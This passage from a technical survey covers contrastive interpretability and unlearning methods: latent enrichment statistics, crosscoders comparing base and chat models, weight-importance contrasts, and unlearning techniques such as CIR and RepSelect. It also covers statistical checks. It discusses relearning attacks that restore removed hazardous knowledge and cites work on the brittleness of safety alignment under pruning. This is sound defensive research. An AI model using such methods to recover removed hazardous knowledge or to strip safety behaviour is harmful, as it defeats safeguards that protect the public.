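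However, the ratio is less stable. B was active in 20 target documents and one background document. If it had been active in two background documents, the ratio would be 10, and if it had been active in none, the ratio would be infinite. A common remedy is to add 1 to each count, which gives B a ratio of 21/2 = 10.5 and leaves A at 1.2.

Neither score shows whether the difference could be due to chance. A z-score divides the difference by its standard error:

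z = (p_T − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_T + 1/n_B))

Here p_T and p_B are the two shares, n_T and n_B are the numbers of documents, and p is the share in both sets combined. For A, p is 0.55 and the standard error is 0.0222, so z = 0.10 / 0.0222 = 4.5. For B, p is 0.0105 and the standard error is 0.00456, so z = 0.019 / 0.00456 = 4.2.

For a single latent, a z-score above 1.96 would meet the usual 5% standard. But with 65,536 latents, about 3,300 would meet it by chance even if the two sets didn't differ. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, giving a per-latent threshold of 0.00000076, or a z-score of about 4.95. Neither A nor B reaches that z-score with 1,000 documents in each set. With 2,000 in each set and the same shares, both z-scores rise by a factor of √2 and exceed 4.95.

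The formula is only approximate for counts as small as 20 and 1, but an exact test gives B a p-value of about 0.00002, which leads to the same conclusion. If B's true shares are 2% and 0.1%, B would miss the threshold in about one in 14 new samples of 2,000 documents.

These calculations assume independent documents, so counting tokens instead would make the z-scores too large. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, also treat the document as the sampling unit when computing confidence intervals.

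They also describe a problem with counting single latents. One autoencoder may represent a feature with a single latent, while another splits it among several or merges it with a more specific feature. If four latents divided B's documents equally, each would be active in 0.5% of the target and 0.025% of the background. Each z-score would be only about 2.1, even though the feature would be as common as before. Grouping related latents before counting can fix this, but the groups should be chosen using different documents from those in the test, because otherwise one could choose groups that differ by chance. Grouping doesn't help with a latent that is active in every document of both sets. Such a latent scores zero on difference whatever it represents, but it could still matter for safety.

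A third kind of score compares both how often and how strongly a latent is active. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a latent's activations in two image datasets. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. If we apply it only to whether a latent is active, A and B score almost the same, at 0.0073 and 0.0077 bits.

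Flora and colleagues tested their method on pairs of datasets that differed in only a small fraction of images. For example, both sets might consist mostly of ordinary photographs of dogs, but one would also include dogs with surfboards and the other dogs with motorcycles. The cosine similarity between the generated description and the true difference averaged 0.55 for their method and 0.30 for VisDiff, which captions images and asks a language model to compare the captions. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the distinguishing images became rarer, while their method was barely affected. These results support using latents to find rare differences, but they don't show that the divergence is better than a simple difference in shares, because VisDiff doesn't use latents.

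For concepts missing from the dictionary, Flora and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, pick the few images most characteristic of each, and caption only those.

### Crosscoders and the sparsity penalty

While counting latents compares two datasets in one network, a crosscoder compares two networks on the same data by training a single dictionary for both. For each input, it computes one list of latent activations f_j, but each latent has two decoder directions, one for reconstructing each network's activation. To study the effect of chat training, researchers use the chat model as the target and its base model as the background.

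A latent that helps to rebuild only the chat model should have a base decoder of length close to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a score from the earlier work that introduced crosscoders:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 when the base and chat decoders are equally long, and 1 when the base decoder is zero. A latent is classed as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base decoder is at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

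They found that many latents that appeared to be chat-only represented concepts the base model also had. The sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents inactive on any given input, caused this. The original crosscoder adds f_j(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the training loss for each latent. This penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. For each model, training finds the contribution a that minimises (true contribution − a)² + 0.4a. The best value is the true contribution minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The chat decoder therefore contributes 0.8 and the base decoder contributes nothing. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of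 the concept.

The second is latent decoupling, which can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. One latent with two decoders of length 1 has a penalty of 2 per unit of activation. Two latents active on the same inputs, one with only a chat decoder and one with only a base decoder, have a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The penalties are equal, so training may split a shared concept into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose decoder directions were identical.

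To detect both problems, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes the chat decoder of a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β f_j(xᵢ) d_chat − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base / β_chat is close to 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if it is equally present in both. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and on the part it misses. In the base activations, the concept is in the missed part after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstructed part after latent decoupling, because other latents have supplied it.

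In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed this check. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of inputs, about 100 per input on average. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short decoder all the way to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because they would take up two of the limited places. The new crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the check. The researchers saw similar effects in two chat models from the Llama 3 family.

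They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the real chat model. They tested the top 3,176 latents of each crosscoder, ranked by Δ. With BatchTopK, the half with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of the response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half. Ranking those latents by Latent Scaling instead recovered most of the advantage, so the original crosscoder had found useful latents, but they could not be identified by ranking on Δ.

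The BatchTopK latents included some for harmful requests, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings. But 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the tokens that mark conversation turns. The chat format seems to be part of the mechanism, because replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone closed at least as much of the gap as the best half of the latents did.

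Even with the fix, Minder and colleagues can't tell whether a chat-only latent is a new concept or an old one that now responds to different inputs. They trained all their crosscoders on activations from the middle layers of small models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered about as much as the part it reconstructed.

### Deciding in advance which latents are exclusive

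Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found the opposite error, in which crosscoders miss latents exclusive to one model. They point out that a shared latent reduces reconstruction error for both models at once, so training tends to favour it. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a BatchTopK crosscoder. Even among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, the Qwen decoder vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

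*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports a similar bias. It compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Some latents that looked shared had exactly opposite decoder directions in the two models. A score such as Δ can't detect this because it compares only decoder lengths. The comparison also has to include direction, at least when both models' activations share coordinates.

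Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. Some latents can reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. The exclusive latents have no decoder for the other model, so that model's reconstruction error can't train them to represent shared concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the divided crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were exclusive latents that represented shared concepts or matched no concept. They think the better recovery is worth the extra false positives in safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than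 checking a false one.

The division also changes what the label "exclusive" means. In an ordinary crosscoder, training determines which latents lack a decoder for one of the models, so a missing decoder is some evidence about the models. In a divided crosscoder, the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in advance, and it stays the same even if the two models are identical. The decoders are therefore weak evidence about the models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found that the exclusive and shared latents of a divided crosscoder formed separate groups on a map of decoder directions, while those of an ordinary crosscoder mixed. Fixing half of each exclusive latent's decoder at zero could produce this separation by itself.

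Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a check that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. Different effects make the latent more likely to be exclusive, although a shared concept could also produce them if a linear map can't translate it well. Exclusive latents from the divided crosscoder received the maximum exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents from the ordinary crosscoder. Shared latents scored about the same in both.

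The divided crosscoder also found several Qwen latents for narratives favourable to the Chinese government and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with one of the Qwen latents switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and that latent was less exclusive to Qwen.

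## Finding the weights that serve the target

Directions and latents describe a network's activations. One can make the same kind of comparison on the weights that produce those activations by looking for weights that matter more for the target than for the background. This requires a score for how much each weight matters on a given dataset.

### Scoring a weight

The score that takes the least compute multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. If a weight is 0.2 and its input has an average size of 10 on computer code and 1 on prose, the weight scores 2 on code and 0.2 on prose. This score needs no gradients, but it doesn't measure whether the weight's contribution affects the network's answer.

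Multiplying a weight by its gradient takes the answer into account. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss (the error that training minimises) by about −w times the gradient. With a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.3, the loss falls by about 0.06. Gradients on different inputs can cancel, and in a trained network their average over the training data is close to zero, so one takes the absolute value of the product for each input before averaging.

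Squaring the gradients also prevents them from cancelling. If the gradient is +0.3 on half of the inputs and −0.3 on the other half, its average is 0 but its average square is 0.09. This average square is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the loss, it approximates the loss's second derivative, so setting a weight of 0.2 to zero raises the loss by about ½ × 0.09 × 0.2² = 0.0018. The Fisher score does not include the weight's size, so it measures sensitivity to a small change rather than the effect of removal.

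All of these scores treat weights separately. If two weights do the same work, removing both can do far more than twice the damage of removing one.

### Contrasting two sets of scores

Suppose that six weights have these scores on code, the target, and on prose, the background.

| Weight | Code score | Prose score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
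| D | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |

The set-difference method takes the top-ranked weights for code and discards any that also rank near the top for prose. The result depends heavily on the cut-offs chosen for the two rankings.

| Code weights kept | Prose weights discarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | Top 2 | B |
| Top 3 | Top 2 | B, C |
| Top 4 | Top 3 | B, D |
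| Top 4 | Top 4 | D |
| Top 2 | Top 4 | None |

C is selected with cut-offs of 3 and 2, although it matters almost as much for prose as for code. B matters four times as much for code as for prose, but it is dropped when the prose cut-off moves from 3 to 4. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so the analysis is worth repeating with several cut-offs.

Ranking by ratio uses those distances, but it puts F first, even though F hardly matters for either kind of text. Ratios of variance had the same problem with the near-empty axis, and the same fix works here. Adding 0.1 to every prose score makes the ratios 6.7 for D, 3.8 for B and 1.8 for F.

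Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used a ratio of Fisher scores to make image classifiers forget part of their training data. Zeroing every weight with a non-zero score on that part would ruin the network, because most weights have one. They therefore select a weight only if F_target > αF_all, where F_all is its score on the whole training set, and multiply it by:

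β = min(λF_all / F_target, 1)

The threshold α determines which weights change, and λ determines how much they shrink. With α = 3, λ = 1 and the prose scores standing in for F_all, B shrinks to 25% of its value, D to 12.5% and F to 5%. The other three weights stay the same. Shrinking makes the cut-off less abrupt, because a weight just above the threshold changes less than one far above it.

Using the whole training set as the background means computing F_all only once, after which the data can be deleted. But the background then contains the target. If the target makes up a fraction p of the training data, F_all is at least p × F_target, so the ratio can't exceed 1/p. If the target is 10% of the data, any α of 10 or more selects no weights.

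Foster and colleagues tested the method on forgetting a whole class of images, a subclass such as rockets, and 100 random images. It performed about as well as methods that retrain the network, and it was 50 to 250 times faster than an earlier method based on Fisher scores.

*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) contrasted code with the Pile, a large collection of general text, and pruned language models in 50 steps. In the largest OPT model, pruning that multiplied perplexity on code by 64 also doubled it on the Pile. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average error in bits per token, so the error rose by 6 bits on code and 1 bit on the Pile. Part of the rise on the Pile may be due to the code it includes. Removing neurons from the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, was more effective than removing attention heads.

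A contrast can also use directions instead of individual weights. Suppose a layer's outputs vary mainly along (0.8, 0.6) on code and along (1, 0) on prose. Subtracting the part of the code direction that lies along the prose direction leaves (0, 0.6), so we can remove the layer's output along the second axis without affecting the main prose direction. The number of directions kept for each set is a cut-off. If we kept two for prose in this two-dimensional example, they would cover the whole space and leave nothing for code.

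Wei, Huang and colleagues applied both set difference and projection to safety data and general-utility data in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024).

### Unlearning and shared activations

These contrasts are most developed in unlearning, which removes a chosen body of knowledge from a trained network. The target, usually called the forget set, is text that expresses the knowledge. The background, called the retain set, is text the network should still handle well.

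The removal should also survive relearning, which is fine-tuning the network on related text to recover the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that retrained models on some of the removed facts, tested them on others, and found recovery rates above 88%. Since the retraining did not include the tested facts, the models must still have contained them in some form.

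Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace this to how weight updates are computed. A module with weights W turns an input activation a into an output Wa. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for the weights is the matrix g aᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. If one entry of a is large on all text, the update changes the whole corresponding column of W, which alters the module's output on all text.

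In Llama-3.2-1B, the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Its similarity with updates for other kinds of facts, such as what water contains, was about 0.1 or less. Much of the Paris update therefore applies to sentences about capitals in general.

Sondej and Yang then used a fact about Rome as the background to decide which parts of the Paris update to block. They compared the damage to the Madrid fact with the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. The damage was 33% of the intended effect when they blocked individual weights, and 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns. The demonstration is small, but the result fits the algebra, because a shared activation changes a whole column and a shared gradient changes a whole row.

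### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Blocking rows and columns is still crude, since one coordinate can take part in representing several things. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, removes directions instead. It works on MLP modules, the same feed-forward parts that were the better place to prune, in these steps:

1. Run the target text forwards and backwards through the network with an unlearning loss. For each token, store the activation a entering each module and the gradient g at its output.
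2. After one pass over the text, compute the mean and the leading principal components of the activations, then do the same for the gradients.
3. On the next pass, remove the mean direction m from each activation, giving a′ = a − (a·m)m. Then remove the leading components vᵢ, giving a″ = a′ − Σ(a′·vᵢ)vᵢ. Filter the gradients in the same way.
4. Multiply the filtered gradient by the filtered activation to get the weight update, and apply it. If desired, also train on some background text.
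5. Recompute the components after each pass, and stop when the loss on general text has risen by 0.1%.

Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. Any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well, but removing the first few activation components was crucial.

For example, suppose the first coordinate is common to all text, and a token has a = (10, 2) and g = (3, 1). The ordinary update is a matrix with rows (30, 6) and (10, 2). After the collapse, a is (0, 2) and g is (0, 1), so the rows of the update are (0, 0) and (0, 2). On another fact with activation (10, 0), the ordinary update shifts the module's output by (300, 100), before scaling by the learning rate, while the collapsed update doesn't shift it. On the original token, the collapsed update still shifts the output by (0, 4).

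The components can come from any dataset, but they worked best when they came from the target text. The rest of the target text then serves as the background for each fact, because the method treats anything that many facts share as irrelevant. This suits a list of separate facts, since each one is rare. It is less suitable for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which Sondej and Yang warn may be common across the training texts, so collapsing the common components could protect the tendency from removal.

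They combined the collapse with a new unlearning loss, MLP breaking, which penalises a module's output for resembling its original output on the target text. With circuit breaking, an earlier loss, accuracy on questions about cyberattacks was 57.2% after relearning. Adding the collapse reduced it to 43.7%, and then switching to MLP breaking reduced it to 37.4%, so the collapse accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction.

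The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and filtered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. CIR lowered accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as the best earlier method on biology and 30 times as much on cyberattacks. These ratios are large partly because the earlier methods lowered accuracy so little, even though Sondej and Yang let them raise the loss on general text by 3%, compared with 0.1% for CIR.

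Sondej and Yang also argue that damage to general performance is a sign of fragile unlearning. In 50 runs, relearning reversed only the unlearning that took place after the loss on background text had risen by 0.1%. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models.

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR independently by adding it to two unlearning losses, MLP breaking and RMU. RMU pushes the model's activations on the target text towards a random vector. As a comparison without CIR, they ran gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the target text. The table gives percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU tests general knowledge. Guessing on the hazardous questions would score about 25%.

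| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Unlearned | Relearned | Biology: MMLU | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 61.3 | 25.1 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
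| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |

Adding the collapse preserved general knowledge with both losses, but its effect on relearning was less consistent. With MLP breaking, it kept biology accuracy close to chance after relearning, but cyber accuracy recovered by 17 points. With RMU, it lowered accuracy after relearning by only 2 to 4 points. Removing common directions therefore seems to limit collateral damage fairly reliably, but whether the removal lasts also seems to depend on the loss.

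### RepSelect and the curvature of the background

CIR removes some directions completely and leaves the others unchanged. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) instead shrinks the leading directions by different amounts. It first trains a small temporary adapter on the target text, so that the unlearning procedure can detect behaviour the model normally suppresses. It then sums the weight gradients over one pass through the target, filters the total once, and applies it as a single update.

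To filter the total gradient G, they write it as a sum of simple matrices:

G = Σ λᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction on the input side, each uᵢ is a direction on the output side, and the singular value λᵢ is the strength of the pair. RepSelect takes the 512 strongest pairs and, on both sides, multiplies the part of the gradient along each direction by λ_min/λᵢ, where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 values. For example, if the singular values are 10, 5 and 1, the factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Applying them twice gives strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so the strongest pair becomes the weakest.

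There is a theoretical reason for such a filter, based on how much an update damages the background. An update ΔW shifts the module's output on a background token by ΔW a, which changes the loss there by about gᵀΔW a. If activations and gradients are independent, the average squared change is:

E[(gᵀΔW a)²] = tr(Σ_g ΔW Σ_a ΔWᵀ)

Here Σ_a and Σ_g are the background covariance matrices of the activations and output gradients, assuming their means are zero. Among all updates that cause the same amount of this damage, the one that raises the error on the target most is:

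ΔW ∝ Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹

where G is the gradient of the target error. The update is thus the target gradient multiplied on both sides by an inverse background covariance. In the earlier example, the ordinary update had rows (30, 6) and (10, 2). Suppose that the background variances are 100 and 1 for the two activation coordinates, and 9 and 1 for the two gradient coordinates. Dividing each entry by the matching pair of variances gives rows of about (0.03, 0.67) and (0.10, 2). The entry that was smallest is now the largest.

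RepSelect is closely related to selective synaptic dampening. The product of the two variances is the Fisher information for a change along that pair of directions, so both methods compare the target with a Fisher score on the background. RepSelect makes this comparison along directions that can combine many weights. Restricting the filter to the leading directions avoids dividing by tiny background variances, which are hard to measure and made the plain variance ratio unreliable.

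The derivation fits a later version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend. This version takes its directions from the background's gradient and divides by squared singular values, because these approximate the background variances. The derivation doesn't describe the version behind the main results, which takes its directions from the target's gradient and divides by singular values.

### Which data and how many components

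Sondej and colleagues compared these choices on three models and five datasets. Two datasets came from WMDP, and the others covered facts about real people, sycophancy, and answers that encourage cruelty to animals. Without any collapse, unlearning failed when damage was kept within the permitted limit. With the recommended version, filtering both the activations and the gradients beat filtering only one of them in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

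The best source of components depended on how strongly the method shrank them. With squared singular values, background data worked better than target data for all three models on the datasets about people, sycophancy and cruelty. For Qwen3.5-9B on the facts about people, for example, the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning was 23.8% with background components and 37.5% with target components. On WMDP, the two sources differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. With unsquared singular values, target data usually did better.

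The first result probably occurs because the wanted structure is common in some targets. The dataset about people has 801 passages on only ten individuals, and every sycophantic answer flatters someone. Components from such a target probably include part of what the method should remove. The backgrounds for sycophancy and cruelty were paired with their targets and contain similar text without the unwanted behaviour, so their components should be safer to suppress.

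With components from the target, results improved as the number of components increased to 128, then barely changed up to 1,024. Leaving out the temporary adapter made no difference on WMDP but lost between 14% and 66% of the gain on the other three datasets.

### How much RepSelect removes

In the main experiments, the researchers compared RepSelect with five earlier methods, stopping each one when the model's predictions on general text had changed by a fixed amount. They then fine-tuned every model on related target text and measured the probability it gave to the forgotten answers. RepSelect reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best earlier method did, with a median of 10 times.

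The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on biology. The strongest earlier method was NPO, which trains the model to treat the target texts as rejected answers.

| Method | Answer probability before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

General knowledge was almost unaffected, with MMLU accuracy falling from 64.0% to 63.8%. Storing the weights at lower precision did not restore the removed knowledge, nor did fine-tuning on ordinary biology text or an attack tailored to the method. In a separate test, the models wrote answers freely. Their word overlap with the correct answer was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect, so some of the correct words still appeared.

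Tendencies were harder to remove. On the animal-cruelty dataset, Llama gave the harmful answers an average per-token probability of 15.6% before unlearning and 12.8% after it, but relearning raised this to 17.8%. RepSelect still helped, because relearning raised the original model's probability even higher, but the difference was only about 13% in relative terms. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions compound across tokens, so a 50-token answer becomes about 0.001 times as likely (0.87 to the 50th power). However, this applies to one particular answer, and a model can express the same harmful content in many other words.

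### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues found a possible reason why avoiding the leading components should make unlearning last. They computed the principal components of a model's activations on the target text, then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few components with the most variance, and relearning often reversed over 90% of this movement. It reversed much less along the minor components, which have little variance.

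They explain this with a simplified, linear model of training, in which the fraction recovered along component k after T steps is:

Rₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, and c is a constant. If cT = 0.3, a component with variance 10 recovers 95%, while one with variance 0.1 recovers 3%. Fine-tuning produces strong, consistent gradients along directions in which the text varies a lot, so it repairs those directions first.

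Minor Component Unlearning removes the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. With MLP breaking alone, it lowered accuracy after relearning by only 3.8 points on cyberattacks and 1.3 on biology. It had a larger effect when added to CIR. A control removed the same number of middle-ranked components or random directions instead, to check that the leading components were responsible.

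| Removed from the loss, in addition to CIR | Cyber accuracy after relearning | Biology accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Leading components | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Middle components | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random directions | 37.6% | 29.7% |

Only removing the leading components clearly helped, which is good evidence for the proposed mechanism. However, there are other ways to improve on CIR. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, gave 28.5% on cyberattacks but 31.4% on biology.

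The measurements behind RepSelect mostly agree with this account. Sondej and colleagues examined about 400 leading components of Llama's activations and calculated what share of each weight update within those components fell in the top 50. An evenly spread update would have about 12.5% there. The share was 34% for relearning, 33% to 41% for the earlier unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. The earlier methods thus changed the weights along the same directions that relearning changes most.

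Xiao and colleagues found that even with CIR, unlearning mostly moved the modules' outputs along their leading components. This can happen because CIR filters out the common directions of the output gradient, which may differ from those of the output itself. This mismatch may also explain why filtering both the update and the loss works better than filtering the update alone.

Sondej and colleagues describe the low-variance directions as specific to the target, but their figures do not support this if specificity means a high ratio of target variance to background variance. The top ten components account for 19.3% of the variance on the target text and 4.5% on the background, a ratio of 4.3. Components 300 to 400 account for 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. A variance contrast would therefore rank the top components highest, although choosing the components from target data tends to raise the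 ratios of the top ones.

The minor components can still be a better place to make changes, even if they aren't specific to the target. Each of components 300 to 400 has about a thirteenth as much background variance as each of the top ten, so changing the weights along them does less damage to the network's performance on other text. They also have little variance on the target, which slows relearning from similar text.

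## Checking that the result is real and specific

Contrastive methods return an answer even if the target and background don't differ. The matrix C_T − αC_B always has a top eigenvector, and some latent always has the highest enrichment. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive PCA gives no p-values, so the researcher has to test the result separately. It makes sense to start with checks that need only stored activations, because a direction that fails them isn't worth testing with steering experiments.

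### Scoring on held-out data

The easiest check is to find the direction using half of the inputs and measure its enrichment on the other half. Suppose the target and background are two samples from the same distribution, with 2,000 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction. The table shows random-matrix theory's predictions for the top direction of contrastive PCA with α = 1.

| Inputs in each set | Target variance | Background variance | Ratio | Ratio on new inputs |
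|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 0.40 | 14 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.3 | 1 |

With 1,000 inputs in each set, the direction seems to have 14 times as much variance in the target as in the background, because the search picks out noise that happens to be high in one sample and low in the other. Even with ten times as many inputs as dimensions, the spurious ratio is 2.3. A real direction keeps most of its enrichment on new inputs, although some decline is normal, so the enrichment to report is the one measured on held-out inputs.

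One can test a difference of means by projecting held-out activations onto it and computing the AUC, the probability that a random target input scores higher than a random background input. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Related inputs should all go in either the fitting set or the held-out set. For example, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) scores its directions on patients not used to fit them.

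This check rules out overfitting but not confounding. The politics direction in the earlier flattery example would pass, because political inputs are more common in both halves of the target than in the background.

### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling shows how large a result would be if the labels carried no information. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Testing High Dimensional Covariance Matrices, with Application to Detecting Schizophrenia Risk Genes*, used it to compare gene activity in the brains of people with and without schizophrenia. The procedure has four steps:

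1. Compute the top eigenvalue of the difference between the two covariance matrices.
2. Pool all the inputs and deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Recompute the top eigenvalue.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled values that exceed the real one.

In the example with 1,000 inputs, the real eigenvalue is 5.6 − 0.4 = 5.2. The shuffled values would also be about 5.2, so the result fails.

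Zhu and colleagues chose the top eigenvalue because it can reveal many small changes together. If all the variances and covariances among 100 genes change by 0.05, no single entry stands out, but the top eigenvalue of the true difference is 100 × 0.05 = 5. They warn that with more dimensions than samples, the measured eigenvalue can be far from the true one, and the eigenvector is almost impossible to recover without further assumptions. They therefore consider only directions that involve a few genes. This restriction probably suits sparse autoencoder latents better than raw activations, where one feature usually spreads over many coordinates.

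A real difference can also be too small to detect. In the same example, a direction with a background variance of 1 must have a target variance of about 2.5 before the top eigenvalue rises above the shuffled values. With 20,000 inputs in each set, about 1.4 is enough. A failed check is therefore weak evidence that the two sets are the same.

Directions with large variance in both sets cause a different problem. Mariétan and Morgenthaler (2020), in *Statistical applications of random matrix theory*, warn that a test of this kind can produce false positives because of residual spikes, which are large eigenvalues that appear even if the two populations are identical. Suppose length and format have a true variance of 100 in both sets. With 1,000 normally distributed scores in each set, the two measured variances would typically differ by about 6, which is more than the 5.2 from all the other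 noise. Shuffling accounts for this automatically, because the shuffled sets vary in length and format too.

The shuffle has to copy the real analysis in every other respect:

- Centre each set on its own mean before pooling, because otherwise a difference in means adds variance to the shuffled sets.
- Shuffle whole texts, not tokens, and swap labels within pairs if the inputs are matched.
- If the labels helped to choose α or the layer, repeat that choice in every shuffle.
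- When comparing latents, record the highest score in the whole dictionary each time, which also corrects for testing thousands of latents.

A low p-value shows that the sets differ, but the difference could still be a mismatch in length or topic.

### Comparing two halves

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine similarity, but two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of 1, because each contains sampling error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification* therefore splits the patients into two halves, estimates the same direction in each, and treats the cosine between the two estimates as the ceiling. If that ceiling is 0.6, a cosine of 0.55 with another direction means the two directions are hard to tell apart.

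*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) builds each emotion direction for a speech model twice, using recordings from two separate groups of five speakers. Across the groups, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. The happy direction had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. If the surprise direction is about as reliable as the angry one, the underlying angry and surprise directions have a cosine of about 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92. The sad direction had a much larger margin, with a cosine 0.58 higher with itself than with the nearest other emotion. Directions with small margins tended to miss their own emotion when used for steering. When the directions shared speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the voices.

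The ceiling from two halves is too low for the full dataset, because each half has twice the noise variance. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses for brain recordings, corrects for this. If ρ is the agreement between halves, two full-sized samples should agree at:

2ρ / (1 + ρ)

The square root of this value estimates the agreement between the full-sample direction and the true one. If ρ = 0.6, the value is 0.75 and its square root is 0.87. The correction works for a difference of means, whose noise shrinks predictably with sample size, but not for eigenvectors, which can change abruptly when two eigenvalues are close.

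The two halves must not share data, because overlap raises their agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the steering direction from 500 pairs of prompts with directions from subsets of those same pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, subsets of 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9, and subsets of 150 gave one above 0.95. If the noise is independent across pairs, a cosine of 0.9 between a subset of 100 and the full 500 corresponds to only about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100.

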